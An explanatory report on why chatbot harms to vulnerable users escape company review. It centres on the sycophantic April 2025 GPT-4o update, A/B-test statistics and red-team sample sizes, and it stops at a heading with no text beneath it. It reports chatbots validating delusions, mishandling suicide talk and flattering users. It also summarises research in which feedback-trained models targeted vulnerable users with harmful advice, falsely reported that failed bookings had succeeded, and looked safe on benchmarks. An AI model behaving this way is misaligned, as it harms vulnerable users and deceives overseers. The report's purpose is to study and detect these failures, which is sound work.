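# Why chatbot failures with vulnerable users go unnoticed until outsiders report them

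## Chatbot failures with vulnerable users and the points where a company could notice them

Many people use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Character.AI for company, advice and emotional support, as well as for schoolwork and office work. Families, journalists, researchers and lawyers have documented conversations in which a chatbot encouraged a delusion, mishandled talk of suicide or deepened a lonely person's dependence on it. The public often heard about these conversations from outsiders before the company acknowledged a problem.

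A chatbot can harm a vulnerable user through a series of replies, none of them shocking on its own. In an invented composite case with ordinary details, a man who is becoming manic has slept three hours a night for a week. He tells a chatbot about his plan for a company, and it praises his energy and asks to hear more. When he mentions that he hardly needs sleep now, it replies that creative people often find their own rhythm. When he says his sister thinks he is unwell, it sympathizes with how lonely it must feel to be misunderstood. By the second evening, it is helping him write a resignation letter and complimenting his courage. Any one of these replies would probably do a healthy person no harm, but together they confirm this man's belief that nothing is wrong, discount the one relative who has noticed, and help him give up his income.

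Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, call this pattern a "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop". They had one language model play users with depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment in 810 conversations with nine chatbots, and another model score the replies. Scores for concerning behavior rose as the conversations went on. They were significantly lower when the simulated user was a psychologically healthy adult making the same kinds of request. The researchers instructed the simulated users to draw out failures, so the experiment shows what chatbots will do under pressure but doesn't measure how often they do it with real people.

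### Who is vulnerable, and what counts as a failure

A vulnerable user is someone whose age, mental state or circumstances make a given chatbot reply more likely to harm them than most people. Vulnerability therefore depends on the reply as well as the person. For example, a strict calorie target that is harmless to many readers is dangerous to someone with anorexia. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) compared the safety scores that chatbot answers received from an evaluator given facts about the user and from one without them. The informed evaluator gave lower scores, especially for highly vulnerable users. When prompts included details that real users might disclose, the answers improved slightly, but the gap remained.

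A failure is a reply, or a pattern of replies, that breaks the company's rules or accepted clinical standards and puts a user at risk. A reply can be a failure even if nobody was harmed, and calling it one does not settle whether it caused what happened afterwards. The company's rules are usually the easier standard to apply. For instance, OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists the promotion of suicide, self-harm or eating disorders among prohibited uses. Clinical judgment is less uniform. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that clinicians who rated replies for the company agreed with one another 71–77% of the time, so some borderline cases will stay arguable.

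The most serious failure is poor handling of suicidal intent, which includes missing indirect signs, supplying dangerous information and steering the person away from help. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) points out that talking about suicidal thoughts can benefit patients, so refusing to discuss them is not a safe default. Good and bad replies can also occur in the same conversation. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), reported that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line to Adam Raine, a California teenager, but also discouraged him from telling his family. Raine took his own life in April 2025. After his parents sued that August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

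A chatbot reinforces delusions or mania when it confirms a false belief, adds to it or helps the user act on it. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) covers 185 accounts that the Human Line Project, a support group, collected through its website. Clinicians found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 of the accounts, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the beliefs. The accounts are unverified and come from people who wanted to report harm, so they don't establish how common the problem is or what caused it.

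Encouragement of disordered eating has had less attention, though the concern is older than ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested the company's technology around 2020 with questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. *Fake Friend* (2025), a test of ChatGPT by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), also includes a case study on eating disorders.

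The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes emotional dependence as intense need and craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, and habits of thought such as self-deception. Heavy use alone does not meet this description. OpenAI looks for exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations, and estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show possible signs of heightened attachment. The chatbot fails when its replies encourage the attachment. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines logs from people who said they had been harmed. All of them had talked to a chatbot that professed romantic love or strong friendship and misrepresented its sentience or abilities.

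Sexual or manipulative talk with minors differs from the other kinds of failure because the user's age alone can make a reply unacceptable. A company's rules may allow a romantic exchange with an adult but not with a child, so the company has to know whether the user is a child. In the best-known case, a 14-year-old became dependent on a Character.AI chatbot. The lawsuit, which *Lost in Delusion* (2026) summarizes, alleges that the chatbot encouraged his suicide in a last, affectionate exchange. Arizona, one of eight US states that sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged minors to disclose personal information and sometimes discouraged them from sharing it with their parents, as Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reported. Both accounts rest on allegations in legal complaints, not on findings.

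### How a company trains, updates and releases a chatbot

A language model begins as a base model, which can continue a text but has no consistent way of treating the user. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training that follows. The company first trains the model to imitate a broad set of ideal replies written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, the company scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of replies that scored higher.

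The scores draw on ratings from paid raters, who compare replies, and from users, who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Since people can't rate every reply, companies commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate a reply. Some of the people involved read real conversations. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reports, based on leaked documents, that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive and personal, to improve the models.

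OpenAI combines several signals in training, including whether a reply is correct, safe and liked by users. The weight on each can decide which replies training favors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest reply scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, and a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If accuracy has a weight of 0.8 and approval 0.2, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.80 to 0.58. If the weights are 0.4 and 0.6, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.74 to 0.60, and training moves the model toward flattery although nobody asked for it. This tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest is called sycophancy. The man in the composite case might well have given every reply a thumbs-up.

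A company can change a chatbot without changing its name. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of its GPT-4o model in roughly the model's first year. For each update, engineers tested many small changes separately, then merged them into one candidate and evaluated it for release. The company can also make some repairs without retraining the model, by rewriting the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation) or restoring an earlier version.

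### The chain of detection

A company has several chances to notice a failure, beginning before release. In a pre-deployment evaluation, also called an "offline evaluation", staff run the model on prepared prompts or conversations. Automated graders, sometimes alongside clinicians, score the replies, and the company decides whether to release the model, repair it or only record the result. A test is launch-blocking if a bad result stops the release. In May 2025 OpenAI said its launch-blocking tests mostly concerned malicious users, though it also checked answers about suicide and health. That October it added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models. Finding a problem does not always delay a launch. Anthropic found that some responses about suicide and self-harm had got worse in its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, dealt with most of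 this by changing the system prompt, and left fixes through training to later releases.

In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a model misbehave before others do. They improvise, follow up on weak spots and report what they find to the developers, who can retrain the model or add safeguards. In 2025, OpenAI red-teamed frontier models and risky new product features, so a routine personality update could be released without it. Experienced staff did talk at length with every new model and judge how it came across, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". Red teamers have usually looked for overtly harmful replies, and Weilnhammer and colleagues argue that they can therefore miss harm that builds up through validation and reassurance.

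Real users first try a new version in an A/B test, which gives two versions of a product to random groups and compares average results. The results come from ordinary use and include ratings, side-by-side preferences, and how often people come back. Product staff read the totals and choose which version to ship. Replies that please most users but endanger a few can raise the average.

After launch, a company can use live monitoring, which means searching or sampling real conversations for signs of harm. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mainly with violence, describes the usual process. Classifiers (programs that score a message or conversation for a property such as suicidal intent) and other automated tools flag an account, and a trained reviewer reads the flagged material in context. The reviewer can dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the user. OpenAI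 notifies the police if it sees an imminent and credible threat to others. If a teenager shows signs of acute distress, it may alert a parent whose account is linked to the teenager's.

Another form of monitoring looks for faults in the model rather than for dangerous users. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used AI judges to search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood worsened. Those conversations were about twice as likely to contain breaches of OpenAI's published rules for model behavior, including some that the users seemed not to have noticed. The analysis covers only past conversations from users whose settings permit it, so it can improve the next model but comes too late to help the person in the chat. It could also miss someone in the early, happy days of a manic episode, because it searches for worsening mood.

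Complaints depend on somebody realizing that something is wrong. When a user or relative writes in, support or safety staff assess the message and can answer it, investigate or pass it on. Anthropic has internal procedures for concerns raised through user reports and third-party referrals. But a person with delusions who has lost insight has no reason to complain. In the survey by Morrin and colleagues, loss of insight appeared far more often in accounts from relatives, partners and friends than in first-hand ones. Other complaints never reach the company. Futurism described a case in which ChatGPT told a user that it had flagged their conversation for review. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, explained that ChatGPT cannot do this.

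If all of this fails, only an outside report can bring the problem to the company's attention. Relatives find the chat history, reporters collect cases, researchers pose as teenagers, and lawyers file complaints. The company then decides whether to acknowledge the problem and change the product. Outsiders were still finding faults in safeguards late in 2026. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report on the parental alerts, and *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) covered tests by Common Sense Media in which the chatbot failed in five areas.

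### What "unnoticed" can mean

Sometimes a company misses a failure because nobody looked for it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, found that in early 2025 the company's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but were not yet searching conversations for self-harm or psychological distress. A company can also miss a failure because its tests measure something else. For example, a test made of single messages doesn't show how a model behaves over two evenings of conversation. The remedy in both cases is a new test or a new search.

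In other cases a system recorded the failure, but nobody read the record, or nobody read it in time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing material among millions of ChatGPT messages. A better classifier might only lengthen the queue, because there are too few readers. This problem can be hard to recognize from outside. When CCDH researchers used the account of a simulated 13-year-old to report harmful content through OpenAI's European form, OpenAI did not respond to 19 of 20 reports, according to CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The lack of response doesn't show whether nobody read the reports or someone read them and set them aside.

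Some failures were noticed by people who were then overruled. OpenAI has admitted that it released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 although some of its expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, and it later called the decision wrong. More tests or more readers might not have helped, since the warning had already reached the people deciding and the testers had no power to stop the release. Krueger's warnings are a less clear case. She told the Times that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen", but colleagues had argued at the time that adults should be free to use companion chatbots, and OpenAI did eventually stop working with Replika, the companion app that had prompted the debate.

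A failure can go unnoticed in more than one of these senses, depending on which part of the company one looks at. In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a series of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them better than any person ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. Altman forwarded the messages and asked for someone to look into them. The company's leaders had seen the complaints, but its investigators still had no search that would have found the conversations behind them.

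## How pre-launch tests and user ratings passed a harmful update

About a month after those emails reached Altman, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o praise users extravagantly and encourage some of their worst ideas. This is the best documented case of a harmful change passing a company's review, because OpenAI published an account of it and employees later described it to reporters.

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million. OpenAI finished rolling out the update on April 25, 2025, and complaints began right away. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, one user asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. Other replies were dangerous. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government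 technologists, cites a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of the user "for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

Such examples come from users' own reports, but OpenAI acknowledges the general pattern. It wrote in its longer account that the model had validated doubts, fueled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and that this raised safety concerns about mental health and over-reliance.

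### What each review step reported

Engineers had built many slightly different versions of the update. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety evaluations and tested those on some of its users. Staff called the winning version HH. The table combines OpenAI's description of its review with what employees told the two reporters.

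| Review step | What it covered | What it reported about HH |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Math, coding, chat performance, personality, general usefulness | Generally good results, including on behavior |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | Among the best scores of the many candidates |
| Expert "vibe checks" | How the model comes across in long use | Tone and style had changed, and the model felt slightly off |
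| Small A/B tests | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |

OpenAI admits it had no pre-deployment evaluation for sycophancy. Its published rules for model behavior already discouraged sycophancy, and it was researching mirroring and emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the release process. A sycophancy test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The good offline results may well have been accurate for what they covered.

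The safety evaluations had a different gap. Tests aimed at malicious users check whether the model will help someone who wants to do harm, but the manic man in the composite case wants to start a company, and none of his requests break a rule. The questions about suicide and health could also miss the problem, because a model can answer a direct question about suicide correctly and still congratulate someone for stopping their medication.

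Accounts differ on how much the people who talked to the model at length noticed. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some worried about tone and style and some said the behavior "felt" slightly off. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never entered the formal test results. If the employees are right, though, staff had identified the problem before release, and "slightly off" understates what they found.

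The order of the tests is also unclear. OpenAI says it runs an A/B test once it has done its safety checks and believes a model is a good candidate. In the reporters' account, the vibe check came after the A/B test, so the testers were objecting to a model that users had already preferred.

OpenAI says it then had to decide whether to withhold an update with good evaluations and A/B results solely because of subjective impressions. It launched the update, citing positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI runs vibe checks to catch problems that automated tests and A/B tests might miss, though it is understandable that a preference measured across many users looked like firmer evidence than the unease of a few colleagues. If testers object that a model is too eager to please, positive user feedback doesn't address their objection.

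### The change in training

The HH update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It thought the user ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because they can favor agreeable replies.

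Changes can pass separate tests and still fail when combined. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old training favors an honest reply over a flattering one by 0.10 points. The signal from users' thumbs ratings moves the balance toward flattery by 0.06, and two other changes move it by 0.03 each. Each change alone leaves the honest reply ahead, but together they move the balance by 0.12, which puts the flattering reply ahead by 0.02.

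Employees similarly told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the training had put too much weight on exchanges that users liked. Other causes may have contributed. Georgetown Law quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory does so broadly. The thumbs signal is the most likely main cause, but this is unproven because OpenAI's account describes no experiment that removed only that signal.

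Research on open models gives another reason for caution. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three model families whose developers had published a copy from every stage of training. After being trained to imitate ideal replies, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after training on preferences. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

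*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. Base models seldom dropped an answer when the user objected, while every model with further training did. The base models that Yang and colleagues tested, by contrast, gave up correct answers under pressure more than half the time. Neither result implies that sycophancy requires user ratings.

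These findings don't rule out the thumbs signal as a cause in OpenAI's case. Yang and colleagues studied small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, that learned from prepared preference data instead of live public ratings. More importantly, HH was noticeably more sycophantic than the version before it, and the early training that both versions shared cannot explain that difference. It could help explain why the version before HH was also sycophantic.

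### The return to an earlier sycophantic version

OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, an update from late March. Altman had publicly complained that recent updates left ChatGPT "sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was one of them. Going back further would have meant losing GG's gains in math, science and coding, so OpenAI made GG the default again for hundreds of millions of people.

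Within days, OpenAI removed the version that had irritated its most vocal users, which ended the most conspicuous flattery and the embarrassment over it. But the reporters write that through the spring and summer some people went on talking to ChatGPT for many hours a day while it agreed with whatever they believed. They found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine hospitalizations and three deaths. Their count doesn't establish which version each person was using, or that the replies caused the crisis. OpenAI didn't introduce a less validating default model until August, when it released GPT-5.

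### How an average hides harm to a few people

A/B tests compare averages, which rare harms hardly change. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. In an A/B group of 100,000 users, that would be about 70 people.

Suppose each user scores 1 if satisfied and 0 if not, and the new version turns all 70 from satisfied to harmed. The average score falls by 70/100,000, or 0.0007. Chance alone produces larger differences. For a yes/no rating, the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in an average, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of satisfied users and n is the number of users. If half are satisfied, the standard error is about 0.0016, more than twice the drop caused by the harm.

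An A/B test has random error in both groups, which raises the standard error of the difference between them to about 0.0022, three times the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual threshold for statistical significance, the company would need about 8 million users in each group. This assumes that nobody else's satisfaction changes. If one in a thousand of the other users goes from dissatisfied to satisfied because the chatbot is now a little warmer, average satisfaction goes up.

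*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which Meta trained versions of a chatbot to earn more "Love Reactions", the heart emoji that users of Meta AI can attach to a reply. Meta compared the versions on live users, with about a million prompts for each. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of replies, or 1,000 per million. The version with the strongest training got 28% more, about 1,280. The standard error of that difference is about 48 hearts, so the increase is very unlikely to be due to chance.

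OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a million prompts would include 100 such messages. At the ordinary rate, these would receive one heart in every ten tests of this size. The numbers are only illustrative, because ChatGPT and Meta AI have different users. But a test can measure very well what most people like and still have almost no chance of registering what happens to this group.

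A company could avoid the problem by comparing the 70 people in one group with the corresponding 70 in the other, where a change from satisfied to harmed would be obvious. But it would first have to identify them, and in April 2025 OpenAI had no search that could do that.

User ratings are also insensitive to safeguards for rare conversations. OpenAI later ran an internal test of safety summaries, a feature meant to help ChatGPT recognize risk that becomes clear only over time, and found no meaningful user preference between replies with the feature and without it. This suggests that the feature didn't make ordinary chats worse, but it also means that user preference would have given OpenAI no reason to add it.

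Dilution can explain why a test misses a rare harm, but not a common one. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI may be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people could be prone to delusional thinking. Most of these people would presumably not be harmed. But if an update did harm 5% of users, and all of them became dissatisfied, average satisfaction would fall by 0.05, more than 20 standard errors. An A/B test could miss a harm that common only if the users it affected did not give lower ratings.

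### Why harmed users may give good ratings

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. A Claude model classified each conversation for three risks: that it could distort the user's beliefs about reality, that the user was handing over moral judgments, and that the user was handing over decisions or actions that ought to reflect their own values. Conversations with a moderate or severe level of any of these risks received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

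The researchers then looked at conversations with signs that the harm had happened. Ratings were far below average when users had acted against their own values on the chatbot's advice. These users often expressed regret, for example after sending a message the chatbot had written and realizing that it didn't sound like them. But ratings were still above average when users had adopted false beliefs. In a separate sample of Claude conversations, most people who had adopted and acted on such beliefs continued to hold them.

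A thumbs-down can warn a company about harm that the user recognizes, but users don't recognize their own delusions as harm and can give a high rating to a conversation that reinforces them. The study is limited because people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more skeptical reply. Still, if people disliked having a false belief confirmed, their ratings should have been below average.

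Sharma and colleagues also tested what happens when a company filters user preferences through a reward model instead of training directly on ratings. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw a chatbot into the same three kinds of failure and generated up to 32 replies to each. They then used one of Anthropic's reward models, which the company had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, to select the best reply. Its selections were about as good as random picks. The bias toward harmful replies found in raw ratings had largely disappeared, but the reward model did not favor safer replies either.

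Return visits are a flawed measure for a similar reason. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month. Those with the worst mental and social outcomes were, on average, those who used it the most. Heavy use may have made them worse, or people who were already struggling may have used it more. Either way, an A/B test that treats frequent use as success would count these people among its best results.

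### How A/B testing selects for return visits

If a company tests several versions of a chatbot and keeps the one people return to most, it can end up with a chatbot that is good at bringing people back without having trained it for that purpose. Over many updates, traits that bring people back accumulate, whatever the engineers were trying to improve.

Return visits often reflect usefulness, but flattery can also bring people back, and a count of visits doesn't distinguish between the two. Hannah Wong, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told the Times that the company pays attention to return visits because they show ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Suppose five candidate updates differ at random in usefulness and in flattery, and both affect return visits equally. On average, the candidate with the most return visits will be about 0.8 standard deviations above the mean in both usefulness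 and flattery.

Choosing among a handful of versions is weaker optimization than training, which adjusts a model over thousands of steps, and on its own it might have changed ChatGPT only slowly. But OpenAI trained HH partly on thumbs ratings and then judged it partly on thumbs ratings. A good result in the A/B test was therefore largely to be expected, and was poor evidence that the model was good for people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that daily and weekly return rates had also become an important measure for the product team by then.

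Han and colleagues chose hearts as their training signal partly because hearts predict whether a new user will stay. Users whose share of hearts given on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a vulnerable user may be most exposed. The version that received 28% more hearts scored 16% lower on the company's helpfulness measure and somewhat lower on safety.

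The same researchers found that their reward model could predict the results of A/B tests before launch. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. They suggest using the model to block releases that users would like less, alongside checks of helpfulness, factuality and safety. Low predicted approval alone could then block a release, and a version might fail because it had become less flattering.

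Training a chatbot on user approval does not always make it try to keep users talking, as one result from Meta shows. The versions trained on users' heart reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions, and the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most strongly trained version. People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so the model learned to end chats, sometimes when the user had given no sign of wanting to leave.

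### An experiment with a vulnerable minority

Five months before HH, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had shown in simulation that training on user ratings could go much further. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. Simulated users talked to it and rated its replies. The researchers then trained the model on the conversations with especially high ratings as good examples and those with especially low ratings as bad ones, and repeated the cycle with the new model.

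The researchers tried this in four settings. In one, the simulated user described a harmful temptation, such as drug use, to a chatbot acting as a therapist. In another, the chatbot tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the error. When every user gave ratings that rewarded bad behavior, the model learned it within a few cycles. The therapist chatbot encouraged the drug use, and the booking assistant falsely said the booking had gone through.

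Users are unlikely to all reward a therapy chatbot for encouraging drug use, so the researchers then divided the therapy users into two kinds. Most had background descriptions implying that they were independent and could make their own decisions, and they rated replies sensibly. The rest seemed gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and gave high ratings when it encouraged harmful behavior. Even when only 2% of users were of the second kind, the model learned to encourage harmful behavior in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

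The model could get the highest total reward only by treating the two kinds of user differently, and the background descriptions let it tell them apart. Its training included no instruction to look for vulnerable people. In one comparison, the researchers gave the trained model two users who differed only in those character traits. It advised one properly but encouraged the vulnerable one. The model still treated the two kinds of user differently when the descriptions no longer called the vulnerable users gullible.

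A company that tests on typical users would not find this fault by running more of the same tests, because the model behaves well every time a tester writes like an independent adult. The tester would have to write like one of the people the fault affects. Williams and colleagues also ran published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity on the model trained with 2% vulnerable users, and its scores were no different from those of the original model.

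The obvious remedies only partly worked. Adding conventional safety examples did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. The researchers also had another language model remove harmful conversations before training, which worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk people out of booking, which was harder to detect.

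Every user in this experiment was a program, and the researchers decided in advance which replies the vulnerable ones would reward. The models were small, although the same problems appeared in a 27-billion-parameter model. The experiment therefore shows that this kind of training can produce targeted harm, but not how often it does so in commercial products. The researchers respond that the same result would occur if only a small fraction of real users rated replies this way. The Claude ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied make it more plausible that some users do, at least among those who have come to hold false beliefs.

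HH was a cruder failure than the one in the experiment because it flattered people in general, including those who found flattery ridiculous and posted the results. If it had learned to flatter only people who responded well, the public would have had little to mock, and the model might have felt normal to OpenAI's own testers. In April 2025, those testers were the only part of the review to notice anything. Later work has confirmed that real users' ratings can change a chatbot's personality, as the hearts did at Meta. Han and colleagues divided their results by what people were using the chatbot for, which shows where approval rose but not whether the model had begun to treat some people differently.

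### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

A week after the release, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over behavior problems, such as deception or problems with personality. It also committed to stopping a release if testers had a bad impression of the model, even when the A/B results looked good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to testers' impressions ("vibe checks"), and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models before launch.

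For the first few months, outsiders could not tell whether any of this had happened. In a brief at the end of July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification. Georgetown Law also asked who had authorized the April release and what threshold the update had to meet. OpenAI answers neither question in its two public accounts.

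OpenAI did later test for sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report released with GPT-5 in August, gives the latest version of GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. The real-traffic figures are more persuasive because OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and models generally do well on measures they were trained on. These figures also show that an A/B test can detect a behavior problem when someone scores the replies for that problem instead of counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

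At that point OpenAI was still working out how to measure emotional dependency and distress. That autumn it built a deliberately difficult test of conversations about psychosis, mania and delusions. The August version of GPT-5 gave the desired kind of reply only 27% of the time, while an updated version did so 92% of the time. The August model had passed a review that by then covered sycophancy but did not yet cover conversations of this kind.

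Outsiders have difficulty telling whether behavior tests can stop a launch. In October, OpenAI announced tests on mental health and emotional reliance, and by November they were part of its safety review. Yet OpenAI acknowledges in its report on GPT-5.1, released that month, that the Instant version did slightly worse on the mental health test than the October version of GPT-5, though better than the August version. A small decline on a very hard test may be reasonable to accept. But a launch-blocking test needs a score below which the company will not release the model, and an outsider who doesn't know that score can't tell whether the test could have stopped GPT-5.1 or OpenAI merely recorded the result. The software developer Simon Willison complained that the report gave "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests contained beyond the names of broad categories.

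OpenAI kept reporting mental health evaluation results in 2026. The review site AI Productivity noted that GPT-5.4 Thinking had outperformed every earlier model in the series on the company's mental health evaluations. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra gave safer replies than its predecessor in severe cases where the danger lies in the broader context rather than in an explicit request. Those cases are much closer to the composite case than the April 2025 tests for malicious users were. These are the company's own measurements of how the models scored, and they don't show what OpenAI would do if its testers disliked a model that users loved.

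The alpha phase is the vaguest of the promises, since OpenAI planned it only for "some cases" and did not specify which. It would probably have helped with HH, whose most vocal users hated it as soon as they could comment in words. It is less likely to help with failures that users don't complain about, because a volunteer who believes that ChatGPT is revealing the mysteries of the universe to him would probably recommend the new version.

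## Why ordinary red-team samples miss rare and slow failures

Red teamers look for failures that a contented volunteer might not report, but they can find only those that occur in their own conversations, and they have far fewer conversations than the public does. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions a day.

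### The chance of seeing at least one failure

Suppose a chatbot fails in a share p of conversations, and testers hold n independent conversations. The chance that all of them go well is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If the chatbot fails in 1% of conversations, testers who hold 100 conversations have a 63% chance of seeing a failure and will miss the problem more than a third of the time.

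The formula also shows how high the failure rate p could plausibly be even when n conversations produce no failures. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper limit close to 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 conversations without a failure, a company can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%.

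OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If the model fails 30% of these people, the chance that a randomly chosen user is someone it fails is 0.0007 × 0.3 = 0.00021, or about 1 in 4,800. The 30% is a guess between the failure rates of the two GPT-5 versions on OpenAI's difficult test, 73% and 8%.

| Randomly chosen users | Chance of at least one failure | Failure rate still possible after a clean result |
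|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 19% | 0.3% |
| 14,300 | 95% | 0.02% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.003% |

A random sample needs about 14,300 users for a 95% chance of including at least one failure. A company that tested the model on 1,000 random users would have an 81% chance of seeing no failures. If testers present signs of psychosis or mania in every conversation, nine conversations give a 96% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.7^9). At the same rates, a product with 800 million weekly users would have 560,000 people with such signs each week, and the model would fail about 168,000 of them.

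The sample's makeup therefore matters much more than its size. Testing only the affected group cuts the necessary sample by a factor of roughly 1,400 (1/0.0007), at other failure rates too. If the model failed only 8% of these users, the company would need 36 targeted conversations or about 53,500 random ones.

The rule of three also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains for age and gender groups in drug trials. A random sample of 14,300 users would include only about ten with signs of psychosis or mania. If the model handled all ten well, it could still be failing about a quarter of users with these signs.

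### Who the testers are

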